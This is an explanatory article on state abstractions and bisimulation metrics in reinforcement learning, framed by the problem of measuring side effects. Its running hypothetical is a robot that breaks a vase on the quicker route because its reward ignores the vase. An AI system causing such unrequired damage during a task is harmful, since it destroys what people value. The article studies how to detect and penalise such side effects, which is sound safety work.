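# Choosing State Abstractions: Which Differences Count as Change

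## What is a state abstraction, and why does counting changes need one?

A state abstraction groups full descriptions of a situation and ignores the differences within each group. A road map, for example, shows which roads meet but leaves out potholes and weather. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from trial and reward, study state abstractions mainly because a smaller description makes learning and planning easier. AI safety researchers have another use for them. They want an AI system to do its job without disrupting its surroundings, and to measure disruption they must first decide which differences count as a change.

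Abel (2020) writes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that a state abstraction "determines which changes to the environment count as substantive." He gives the example of a hiker walking back to a tent across a river. Clouds shift, the breeze picks up and a bird flies past, but none of this affects the walk. Six abstract states, representing a few regions of forest, the bridge and the camp, are enough to plan the route.

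### A room with a vase, a door and dust

The standard example in the safety literature comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

We can calculate exactly with a small version of that room. Its floor is a grid of twelve cells, four from west to east and three from north to south. The robot starts in the middle cell of the west side and has to reach the middle cell of the east side. A vase stands on one of the two cells in between. The other eleven cells are covered in dust, which moves when the robot drives over it or when there is a draught. The north wall has a closed door that the robot can push open from the cell beside it.

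A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, in the terms the model uses. A *feature* is one variable in that description. This room has fourteen features: the robot's cell, whether the vase is whole, whether the door is open, and, for each of the eleven dusty cells, whether the dust is settled or stirred. That makes 12 × 2 × 2 × 2¹¹ = 98,304 states. The model leaves out everything else, such as the colour of the walls, so whoever wrote it had already discarded many differences.

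To turn the room into a problem that a machine can solve, researchers add dynamics and a goal. The result is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions, here four moves and a push on the door;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state;
- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later reward worth less than earlier reward.

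Abel's definition also includes the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action.

The *value function* gives the expected discounted sum of future reward from a state, under some policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state). If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the next three steps, then

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

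Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the far side and 0 before that, with γ = 0.9. Driving straight through the vase takes three moves, so the starting state has value 0.9² = 0.81. Going round takes five moves and gives 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The straight route has the higher value because it is shorter and the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

A *state abstraction* is a function φ that maps each detailed state to an abstract state. Detailed states that map to the same abstract state are treated as one. If φ ignores the dust, the 98,304 detailed states collapse to 48 abstract states, each standing for 2,048 arrangements of dust. One abstraction is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if it keeps every distinction the other keeps and at least one more. For example, an abstraction that keeps the vase and the door is finer than one that keeps only the vase. Many pairs can't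 be ordered this way. An abstraction that keeps only the vase is neither finer nor coarser than one that keeps only the door, so we can't always choose between two abstractions by taking the finer one.

### Dropping the dust reverses the order

Assuming still air, we can count what the robot changes on each route. We leave out the robot's own position because the task requires it to change and both routes end in the same cell.

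The quick route breaks the vase and stirs the dust in two cells, for a total of 3 changes. The careful route leaves the vase alone and stirs the dust in five cells, for a total of 5. By this count, the quick route is gentler. If we leave out the dust, the totals are 1 and 0, and the careful route is gentler, even though the room and the robot's actions are the same in both counts.

An engineer might compromise by counting the vase as 1 and each dusty cell as some weight w. The quick route then scores 1 + 2w and the careful route 5w, so they tie at w = 1/3. The careful route has the better score below that weight, and the quick route does above it. Ignoring the dust means setting w = 0, and nothing in the room determines whether that or any other weight is right.

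The choice of state abstraction matters for any penalty on side effects, which are changes that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the present state and the starting one, but warned that such schemes may be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state. In their example, a spinning fan stays the same if the representation records its speed, but keeps changing if it records the angle of the blades.

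### The count can shift with no information lost

So far the trouble came from throwing something away, and one might hope to escape it by keeping everything. That does not work either.

Ignoring the dust, we can describe the vase and the door with two yes-or-no features, "the vase is whole" and "the door is open". We can then replace the second feature with a new one, "exactly one of those two statements is true", which logicians call XOR, for "exclusive or". The new pair carries the same information as the old one, because anyone who knows whether the vase is whole and whether the XOR feature is true can work out whether the door is open.

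At the start, the vase is whole and the door is shut. The XOR feature is true because exactly one of the statements "the vase is whole" and "the door is open" is true. Breaking the vase makes both statements false, so the vase feature and the XOR feature both change, which counts as two changes. Opening the door instead makes both statements true, so only the XOR feature changes. The old description counted the same number of changes for both events.

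There are only three ways to describe the four combinations of vase and door with two yes-or-no features, if one disregards their order and swaps of yes for no. They give these counts:

| Event | Vase and door | Vase and XOR | Door and XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open the door | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Do both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row of the middle column, breaking the vase *and* opening the door counts as a smaller change than breaking the vase alone. This result comes from the encoding. No weighting of the original two features could produce it, because weights that gave 2 for the vase and 1 for the door would give 3 for both.

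A more drastic recoding is common. Abel notes that a programmer can describe a small grid world by coordinates or just number its states. Numbering the states leaves only one feature, so every event changes exactly one feature, whether it moves a speck of dust or wrecks a room.

Someone who started with the vase and the XOR feature would see "the door is open" as a contrived combination of the two. The XOR feature may still be the artificial one, but the description does not show why. A designer therefore has to choose both which states to merge and how to encode or weight the differences that remain.

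### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting changes in vase, door and XOR together treats all three features equally, but every row of the table then comes to 2. Because the rows tie, this doesn't let us avoid the second choice.

The tie is an instance of the *ugly duckling theorem*, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. If every predicate counts equally, any two distinct things are as similar as any other two, so a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. A predicate here is anything that is true or false of each thing, so each predicate corresponds to the set of things it is true of.

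The proof works by counting predicates. Four states have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, hence 16 predicates. A predicate separates two states, say "vase whole, door shut" and "vase broken, door shut", if it is true of exactly one of them. There are two ways to choose which one, and each of the other two states can be in the set or out of it, which gives four possibilities. So 2 × 4 = 8 predicates separate the pair. Of the remaining eight, four are true of both states and four of neither. The count is the same for every pair. With n states, 2ⁿ⁻¹ predicates separate any given pair, which is half of the total.

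So to measure breaking a vase as a bigger change than stirring some dust, we must first choose to favor some predicates over others. The theorem doesn't determine which predicates we should favor, but it gives no reason to think that all choices are equally good.

One way to break the tie is by simplicity. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) starts from the same count but weights each set by the length of a program that generates it, with shorter programs weighing more. This has some appeal, since "the vase is whole" is quicker to specify than a haphazard collection of dust patterns. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with the XOR feature built in would give that feature more weight. The choice of language changes lengths only by a bounded amount, which matters little in large problems, but in a room with four states the bound can exceed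 every length being compared.

### Goodman's case against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman applied the same arithmetic more broadly in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). In the seventh stricture, he considers ways to define similarity by shared properties. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything, and if two things must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Comparing the number of shared properties fails for Watanabe's reason, because any two of n things belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so the count is the same for every pair.

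Goodman argues that we can't solve the problem by counting only the important properties, because which properties are important depends on the context and on who is asking. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the owner cares about their destination, so each may judge different bags to be most alike. Goodman also argues that once someone specifies how two things are similar, calling them similar adds nothing. Saying that two bags are similar in weighing twenty kilos just means that both weigh twenty kilos.

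Biologists ran into a practical version of this. *Similarity* (2010), an Evolving Thoughts blog post on classification in science, describes the "numerical taxonomy" of the 1960s and 1970s, which was supposed to group organisms by computer without any theory. It produced too many different groupings, because the groups changed with the principal components (summary variables computed from the measurements) and with the similarity threshold. Bacteriologists tended to set the threshold at 70%, and other biologists anywhere from 90% to 99%.

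The psychologist Amos Tversky in effect replied that similarity can depend on context without being empty. His contrast model represents each object by a list of salient features and scores similarity as the weighted shared features minus the weighted features that only one of the two objects has. Once the list and the weights are set, the score is exact, and psychologists can test it against people's judgments. The score is also not redundant, because it combines many respects into one graded measure.

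I think that is a good reply to the claim that similarity is useless, but it doesn't address the claim that similarity must be supplemented by something else.

Evolving Thoughts makes the same point about Tversky's measure, which returns only what its user put in. Goodman granted that similarity is perfectly definite within a given context. Both sides imply that the robot's designer should choose the features and weights and be ready to defend them.

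### The frame problem

AI researchers had encountered a related problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. They found it easy to state what an action changes, but they also had to state what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, logic alone does not imply that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes colour. Someone must add that moving preserves colour and that painting preserves position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. The room, with five actions and fourteen features, could need up to 70.

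The natural remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Making this "common sense law of inertia" precise was hard. In a puzzle that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A logic that minimises change permits the expected story, in which the victim dies, but also one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each story has one change after the loading, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer the expected one. Logicians have since found workable solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

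Newer systems still make practical mistakes of this kind. *ProRAC* (2025), which has language models track a situation action by action, reports that the models sometimes update only some of the affected objects and miss indirect effects. It connects these errors to the frame problem and the related ramification problem, which concerns indirect effects.

The philosophical part of the problem is closer to the vase example. Inertia is a safe default only for the right choice of predicates, because whether "most things" stay the same when somebody acts depends on that choice. Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe. We cannot justify a choice of predicates by observing that most things stay the same, because that observation already presupposes the choice.

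The same trick works in the room. Suppose we replace each dusty cell's feature, "the dust is settled", with "exactly one of these is true: the dust is settled, the vase is whole". This loses no information, because the vase still has its own feature. On the quick route, the vase feature changes, and so do the new features of the nine cells that the robot never touched. In the two stirred cells, the changes to dust and vase cancel, so the new features stay the same. The quick route now scores 10, and the careful route still scores 5. Under the original description the quick route scored 3, so the change of encoding alone has reversed the order.

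### Where a choice could come from

A preference among predicates could come from the task, from people, or from the world.

The easiest way to choose an abstraction is to derive it from the task. If dust affects neither the robot's reward nor its future chances of reward, a designer can merge states that differ only in dust without losing anything relevant to the task. An equivalence relation called bisimulation makes this test exact. But the reward for crossing the room doesn't depend on the vase either, so the same test also lets the designer merge states where the vase is intact with states where it is broken.

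The vase's owner would object, and could say so. But relying on people has the same difficulty that Amodei and colleagues raised about penalties. A real room contains many kinds of "vase", and it may not be feasible to list them all in advance.

That leaves regularities in the world. A whole vase moves as one piece, so you can predict where all its parts are from its position, but you can predict little else from a stirred patch of dust. Such differences don't depend on the robot's task or on who owns the vase, but that doesn't establish whether they pick out the features people care about.

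## Which states can be merged without harming a task?

A lenient rule merges two of a robot's states whenever the same action is best in both. A strict rule merges them only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same places. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts these two rules and three intermediate ones into a single hierarchy. Merging states by the most lenient rule can harm even the task itself.

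The rules also use the *Q-value* of an action in a state, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action once and then following some policy. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats from any state, and Q* is the Q-value when the robot acts optimally after its first action. If the robot is one move from the far side and γ = 0.9, moving on has a Q* of 1 and waiting a step has a Q* of 0.9.

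### Five rules for merging

Abel gives the five definitions, and Walsh, Li and Littman list what each one guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The last column is about Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates every Q-value and adjusts its estimates after each step.

| Rule | Merged states must share | Does planning stay optimal? | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | for every action, the reward and the chance of reaching each merged class | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
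| Q^π | Q-values under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q* | optimal Q-values of every action | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| a* | the best action and its value | Yes | May never converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| π* | the best action | Not always | Can converge to a worse policy |

Any abstraction that satisfies one rule also satisfies the rules below it. (Strictly, the second rule must cover only policies that treat merged states alike. A policy that crossed clean floors and stopped on dusty ones would give different Q-values to states that differ only in dust.)

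The first two rules treat the timing of rewards differently. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately has the same value as one that gives a reward of 1 a step later, whatever the robot does. We can merge these states under the Q^π rule but not under the model rule.

Walsh and colleagues built a grid world in which the lower rules produce different abstractions. The agent can move, raise a colour number or raise a counter, but only moving helps it reach the goal. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour number, so the Q* rule has to keep the colour to get the value of that useless action right. The a* rule drops the colour and keeps the agent's two coordinates. The π* rule also drops one coordinate, and planning with only the other gives a worse policy.

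A fork in a corridor shows how this can happen. Each branch ends at a box, one worth 10 and the other worth 1. The π* rule lets us merge the two ends because the best action at both is to open the box. After the merge, both branches seem to lead to the same place. If the branch to the box worth 1 also gives a reward of 0.1 on the way in, the planner will choose it every time. The a* rule forbids this merge because the two ends have different values.

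The a* rule has a milder problem. Merged states have the same value for the best action but can have different values for the others, so the estimates for those actions depend on which of the merged states the agent has been visiting. The estimates may keep changing as long as the agent's behaviour does.

### Splitting a small room into classes

The model rule is *bisimulation*. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) presents an algorithm for finding the coarsest abstraction that satisfies it. The algorithm starts with a few large blocks of states and splits them until no block needs splitting. Dean and Givan developed it further with Matthew Greig in 2003.

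We can run it by hand on a smaller version of the room with three features: whether the robot is on the near or far side, whether the door is open or closed, and whether the vase is intact or broken. That makes eight states. The door now stands in the robot's way, with the vase behind it. The robot can push the door open from the near side, cross quickly and break the vase, or cross carefully without breaking it. A closed door blocks both crossings. Reaching the far side gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, so no action changes anything after that.

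A block is *stable* if, for every action, all its states have the same chance of moving into each block. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Group states by immediate reward. The robot can earn something on its next step only if it is on the near side with the door open. Two states fit that description, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The other six form a second block.
2. Check the block of six. Pushing the door moves the two near-side states into the first block but does nothing in the four far-side states. The block is unstable, so split it into a block of two and a block of four.
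3. Check again. All three blocks are now stable, so stop.

The three classes are "near side, door open", "near side, door closed" and "far side". The door matters only until the robot is across, and none of the classes depends on the vase.

Dean and Givan proved that the coarsest stable partition is unique, so the order of the splits doesn't affect the result. They also proved that an optimal policy for the reduced problem gives an optimal policy for the original. The number of splits can't exceed the number of final classes, but each split can take a lot of computation. If the algorithm describes blocks by logical formulas over the features, finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

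Splitting states more than necessary can save work and is safe, but it gives a larger description. For example, a program that only keeps or drops whole features would have to keep the door feature on both sides of the small room, which would give four classes.

The same method reduces the full room from the start from 98,304 states to 12, one for each floor cell. No two cells merge, because the shortest list of moves from one cell to the goal never reaches the goal from another cell in the same number of steps.

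### What one reward leaves out

The reduced description is enough for planning how to cross the room, but it can't be used to detect the broken vase. A quick crossing that breaks the vase and a careful one that doesn't both lead from "near side, door open" to "far side", so any penalty for change that uses only these classes must treat them alike. Adjusting the weights can't help, because the description no longer includes the vase. The same is true of every side effect that the reward omits, unless it affects the reward the robot can get later.

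If the shards could puncture the robot's wheels, the description would have to include the vase again, because breaking it could delay the reward. But it would include the vase only as a hazard to the robot, and would still leave out a vase that broke safely out of the way.

Dean and Givan's algorithm lets the designer keep the vase's condition in the description, since it accepts any starting partition and preserves the distinctions in it. If the starting partition separates states by reward and by whether the vase is intact, the algorithm produces six classes. Once the designer has decided that the vase matters, the algorithm computes what else must stay in the description as a result.

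A second reward has the same effect. Suppose the vase's owner gains 1 for every step in which the vase is intact, including steps after the robot has stopped. This reward alone gives four classes. The four states with a broken vase merge into one class, because the owner can gain nothing more in any of them. The states with an intact vase fall into the same three classes as before, because a quick crossing is possible at once, possible after a push, or no longer possible.

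To serve both rewards, we take the *common refinement*, which separates two states if either partition separates them. Its six blocks are the three original classes with the vase intact and the same three with it broken. These blocks are also stable, and they omit only whether the door is open after the robot has crossed.

The rewards have to continue after the robot arrives. If they stopped when the task ended, all the far-side states would merge, leaving five classes. The two crossings would again lead to the same class and earn the same reward, even though one of the rewards was meant to protect the vase.

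| Rewards admitted | Classes | Differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| Crossing | 3 | Position, and the door on the near side |
| Crossing and vase | 6 | Those, and the vase |
| Every possible reward | 8 | All |

With no reward, the starting partition is a single block, which is already stable. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that neural networks can fail in a similar way. A network trained only to predict its own next abstract state can succeed by mapping every input to zero.

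At the other extreme, if we admit every reward function, we can't merge any states, because for any two states some reward function is 1 in one and 0 in the other. This is the ugly duckling problem again, since a reward function that is 1 in some states and 0 in the rest is a predicate. If we derive an abstraction from rewards, we therefore have to choose which rewards to admit instead of which predicates.

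Walsh and colleagues propose a compromise for an agent that will face many related tasks. Their algorithm takes a sample of tasks, finds an abstraction for each, and keeps a feature if any task in the sample needs it. They warn that a small sample may miss a feature that an unusual task depends on. The vase therefore stays in the abstraction only if some task in the sample needs it. Designers of side-effect penalties based on auxiliary goals must similarly choose which goals to include.

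A designer can also shrink the problem by leaving out states that can't occur, which doesn't require deciding what matters. *Reachability-based model reduction for Markov decision process* describes a method that does this before it looks for states to merge. If our robot always starts on the near side with the door closed and the vase intact, it can reach only four of the eight states. These include the far side with the vase intact and the far side with it broken, so leaving out unreachable states keeps the difference we care about. The method loses that difference only if it then merges states using the crossing reward alone.

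### States that are nearly alike

Exact rules often merge very little, because two real situations seldom have exactly the same rewards and prospects. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied what happens if we relax them. In their version of the Q* rule, we may merge two states if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the merged problem loses at most

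2ε / (1 − γ)²

of value in the original one, from any state.

The proof first shows that merging can shift each Q-value by up to ε/(1 − γ), since errors add up over future steps. The planner may then overrate one action and underrate another, so its choice can be worse than the best action by up to twice that amount. It may make such a mistake at every step, so the bound has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

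For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so this tolerance could reduce the value by up to a fifth of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the same ε gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because the maximum is only 100. The bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2.

The guarantee for merging states with similar rewards and transitions is much weaker, because its bound on the loss also grows with the number of states. With only eight states and the same ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 146, even though the largest possible loss is 10. These bounds cover the worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

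Near-equality also isn't transitive. Suppose three states have Q-values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With ε = 0.01, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, so there is no longer a unique coarsest abstraction. Abel restores transitivity by sorting Q-values into intervals of fixed width and merging states whose values fall in the same intervals, but two almost identical states can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A graded distance between states lets us put off drawing boundaries.

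None of this protects the vase, because the bound concerns only the reward the designer wrote down. Adding a small reward for keeping the vase intact may not be enough either. Suppose the designer adds 0.0005 to the crossing reward for each step in which the vase is intact. With γ = 0.9, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.005. Since this is less than ε = 0.01, the relaxed rule would still allow us to merge states where the vase is intact with states where it is broken.

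### When merging makes the past matter

Merging states can break the Markov property, because what happens next may then depend on the past as well as the present. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) give a five-state example in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1.

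Suppose we merge 2a and 2b. The result of action a in the merged state then depends on how the agent got there. It will certainly reach state 3 if its previous action was a, and state 4 if it was b. An abstract model that uses only the current state has to average the two outcomes in some proportion. With equal weights, it predicts a half chance of each and an expected reward of 0.5, which is wrong for both histories.

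The same thing happens in our small room if we merge "door open" with "door closed". Whether the robot can cross then depends on whether it has already pushed the door.

A short memory would fix this in these examples, but not in a four-state problem that Allen and colleagues describe. In that problem, the agent enters a merged pair of states and can repeat one action there indefinitely without learning which of the two it is in. To predict what the other action will do, it has to remember how it entered the pair, which may have been any number of steps ago.

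This makes learning harder, because the right weights for the merged states depend on how often the agent visits each one and therefore change as its behaviour improves. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023) shows that the samples an agent collects through an abstraction are no longer independent, while most guarantees for learning a model require independent samples. It recovers guarantees using martingales, a mathematical tool that can handle this kind of dependence.

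A state abstraction can fail to be Markov even when a coarser one is Markov. Abel considers an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end, where only progress along the hallway matters. Merging the cells in every row keeps the model exact, because a step forward always leads to the next row. Merging the cells in just one row keeps more detail but makes the model inexact. When the agent steps out of that row, the cell it enters depends on where in the row it was standing, and the model no longer includes that information.

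Bisimulation always keeps the Markov property. The Q* and a* rules can lose it and still give an optimal plan, so an inaccurate model may be good enough for the task. But such a model is a poor basis for measuring side effects, which requires predicting how the robot's actions will affect everything else.

Allen and colleagues found reward-free conditions that preserve the Markov property. They train a network to identify which action led from one state to the next, and whether one state actually followed the other. In our small room, the first task would require the network to retain information about the vase in states on the far side, because only the vase distinguishes a quick crossing from a careful one.

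### Paying for each bit

So far we have fixed a rule and then asked how much it lets us merge. We can instead put a price on detail. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing messages, looks for the shortest description that keeps errors tolerable. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies it to states and actions together. Leaving the actions aside, the method minimises

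bits of information kept about the state + β × distortion.

Here distortion measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in what follows them. A larger β penalizes detail less, so it gives a finer description. The abstraction can also be "soft", meaning it assigns a detailed state to several abstract states with different probabilities.

Rosas uses this to decide how detailed an agent's description should be as it learns. The error in the agent's estimated values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two parts. The first comes from not yet having solved the simplified problem, and the second comes from the simplification itself. Once the first part has shrunk to about the size of the second, more practice on the simplified problem helps little, so the method raises β and continues with a finer description.

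Rosas tested the adaptive method on three standard problems: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. Exact bisimulation didn't compress any of them. The adaptive method reached optimal performance while keeping the equivalent of 32%, 16% and 13% of the original state-action pairs, respectively. It could do so because it tolerates errors in value that don't change the best action. All three problems are small enough for a computer to list every state, and Rosas leaves larger ones to future work.

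If all the states in the eight-state room are equally likely, a full description takes 3 bits. The three classes for the crossing reward take 1.5 bits on average and have no distortion. The six classes that include the vase take 2.5 bits, so keeping the vase takes exactly one more bit. If only crossing is rewarded, that bit doesn't reduce the distortion, so the method will drop the vase however high we set β. If the reward also includes a term for the vase, the extra bit is worth keeping only when β times the distortion it removes is more than 1.

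## How can the difference between two states be measured by degree?

Exact bisimulation is brittle. It separates a state that pays a reward of 1 per step from one that pays 0.999999 as completely as from one that pays nothing. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates the problem with four states and a single action. Only one state, v, can pay a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is even slightly above zero, v forms a class of its own, and two of the other states, s and t, are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same chance of moving to v. Researchers usually estimate such chances from data, and two estimates almost never match exactly.

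Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test for bisimilarity with a *bisimulation metric*, a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows as their rewards and future behavior differ more.

### An equation with the distance on both sides

The distance between states s and t is the solution of

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R × |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

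The first term compares the immediate rewards for taking action a in each state. The second compares the probabilities of each next state, given by P(s, a), using the *Wasserstein distance* W. We can picture each set of probabilities as a heap of sand spread over the states. W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where the work of moving sand from state x to state y is the amount moved times d(x, y). The weights c_R and c_T set how much each term counts.

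The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, because W depends on d. To solve it, we start with a distance of zero between all states, calculate the right-hand side for every pair, and repeat using the results as the new distances. If c_T is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T, so the distances converge to a single solution, called a *fixed point*.

Take two absorbing states, meaning states that the robot can never leave. One pays 1 per step and the other pays 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the equation becomes

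d = 0.1 + 0.9d

so d = 1. The repeated calculation gives 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and comes within 0.01 of the answer after 44 rounds. If the second state paid 0.999999 instead, the distance would be 0.00001, so a negligible difference in reward now gives a negligible distance.

When transitions are random, we also need to compare the probabilities of reaching each next state. Suppose states A and B have one action each and give the same immediate reward. A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and to one that gives 0.9 with probability 0.4. B leads to each with probability 0.5. To turn one distribution into the other, we move 0.1 of the probability over a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance W is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, d(A, B) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

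Ferns and colleagues also tried a simpler metric that treats all non-bisimilar states as equally far apart when it compares futures. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests on a 5 × 5 grid, but its comparison of futures was still as brittle as bisimulation. When later rewards counted heavily, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance for merging increased.

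### What a small distance guarantees

Let V* be the value of a state when the robot acts optimally. Ferns and colleagues proved that if c_T is at least γ, then

c_R × |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

With γ = 0.9, the two absorbing states have values of 10 and 9. The difference of 1 equals the distance between the states, so the bound is tight in this case.

States that are close together must have similar values, but states that are far apart can have similar values too. In the small room with the door in the robot's way, being on the near side is worth 1 if the door is open and 0.9 if it is closed, since the robot can push the door and cross one step later. These values differ by only 0.1, but the distance is 1.81 because the equation takes the maximum over all actions, including ones the robot would never choose. Here the maximum comes from trying to cross, even though the robot wouldn't try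 this with the door closed. The reward is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed, and the resulting states are 0.9 apart, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9.

To turn the metric back into a state abstraction, we can pick some seed states and group every other state with a seed within ε of it, though different seeds can give different groups. The value of a group then differs from the value of any state in it by at most 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)). With ε = 0.01, c_R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2.

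### What the weights change

Ferns and colleagues suggest setting c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ, which keeps every distance between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range. The distance between the two absorbing states is then 0.1 instead of 1. Every other distance also shrinks by a factor of ten, so their order stays the same.

Changing c_T does. Suppose c_R = 1. In one pair of states, the rewards differ by 0.5 once and everything afterwards is the same. In another pair, the rewards differ by 0.1 at every step forever.

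| Difference | c_T = 0.9 | c_T = 0.8 | c_T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, at every step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With c_T = 0.9, the distance for the small lasting difference is twice the distance for the big brief one. With c_T = 0.5, it is less than half. If γ is still 0.9, the guarantee about values no longer holds in the last two columns, because c_T is below γ. In the last column, for example, the lasting difference changes the value by 1 but gives a distance of only 0.2.

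If the reward leaves out the vase, breaking it still counts as a distance of zero, whatever c_R and c_T are.

The metric registers even the small bonus for the vase, 0.0005 per step, that approximate merging could ignore. The distance between the states with the vase intact and broken is d = 0.0005 + 0.9d, so d = 0.005. But the near side with the door open is slightly more than 1 away from the far side, so breaking the vase counts as a change about 200 times smaller than getting across the room. The metric measures change by degree, but the degree comes from the reward that the designer assigned to the vase.

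### Comparing states under one policy

The full metric takes a lot of computation. The first room had 98,304 states, which makes almost five billion pairs, and each round requires solving a sand-moving problem for every pair and every action. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) addresses both this problem and the "pessimism" of taking the maximum over all actions.

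In Castro's example of pessimism, two states have the same actions, a and b, but a is best in the first state and b is best in the second. The agent can earn K per step from either state, so with γ = 0.9 both have a value of 10K. The bisimulation metric still puts them 10K apart because it compares a with a and b with b. An earlier variant, the *lax bisimulation metric*, solves this by letting a in one state match b in the other, but useless actions still affect the distance.

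Castro instead compares what happens under one policy π:

d^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ × W(P^π(s), P^π(t))

Here r^π(s) is the average reward for the next step if the agent follows π, and P^π(s) gives the probabilities of the next state. This definition no longer takes a maximum. Under the optimal policy, the agent receives a reward of K at every step from either state in the example, so the distance between them is zero. The bound on values still holds, with |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t).

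Castro notes that pessimism can be desirable when the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour. Suppose the robot is penalised for breaking the vase, which is glass in one state and unbreakable plastic in another. A robot that always goes round the vase gets the same rewards in both states, so the policy-dependent distance between them is zero. The original metric also considers driving into the vase, so it puts the states apart by at least the size of the penalty. A designer who wants to know what could go wrong would prefer the original metric.

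If taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the Wasserstein term reduces to the distance between the two next states. Castro used this to train a neural network to estimate the distance between two states. The training target is the difference in reward plus γ times the distance that an older copy of the network estimates between the next two states. Castro tested the network on agents that had already learned to play three Atari games. In Space Invaders, its estimates reflected more than differences between pixels. The estimated distance from the opening frame peaked when the agent destroyed an alien, and the most distant frames were typically those in which the agent was about to be killed.

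*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) extends the idea beyond robots and games. It adapts the same kind of fixed-point equation to measure how consistently language-model agents behave.

### Building the metric into a network

Castro's network only outputs a distance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, wanted a description of the state that an agent could use for acting. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, has an *encoder*, a network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They train it so that distances between embeddings match the metric:

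1. The agent acts, and stores each image, action, reward and next image.
2. The program draws a batch of these records and shuffles a copy of it, which pairs the records at random.
3. For each pair, it calculates the target: the difference in reward plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next embeddings. A second network makes the predictions as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, for which a simple formula gives the distance.
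4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the squared gap between this target and the actual distance between the two embeddings.

The policy and the prediction network learn alongside the encoder.

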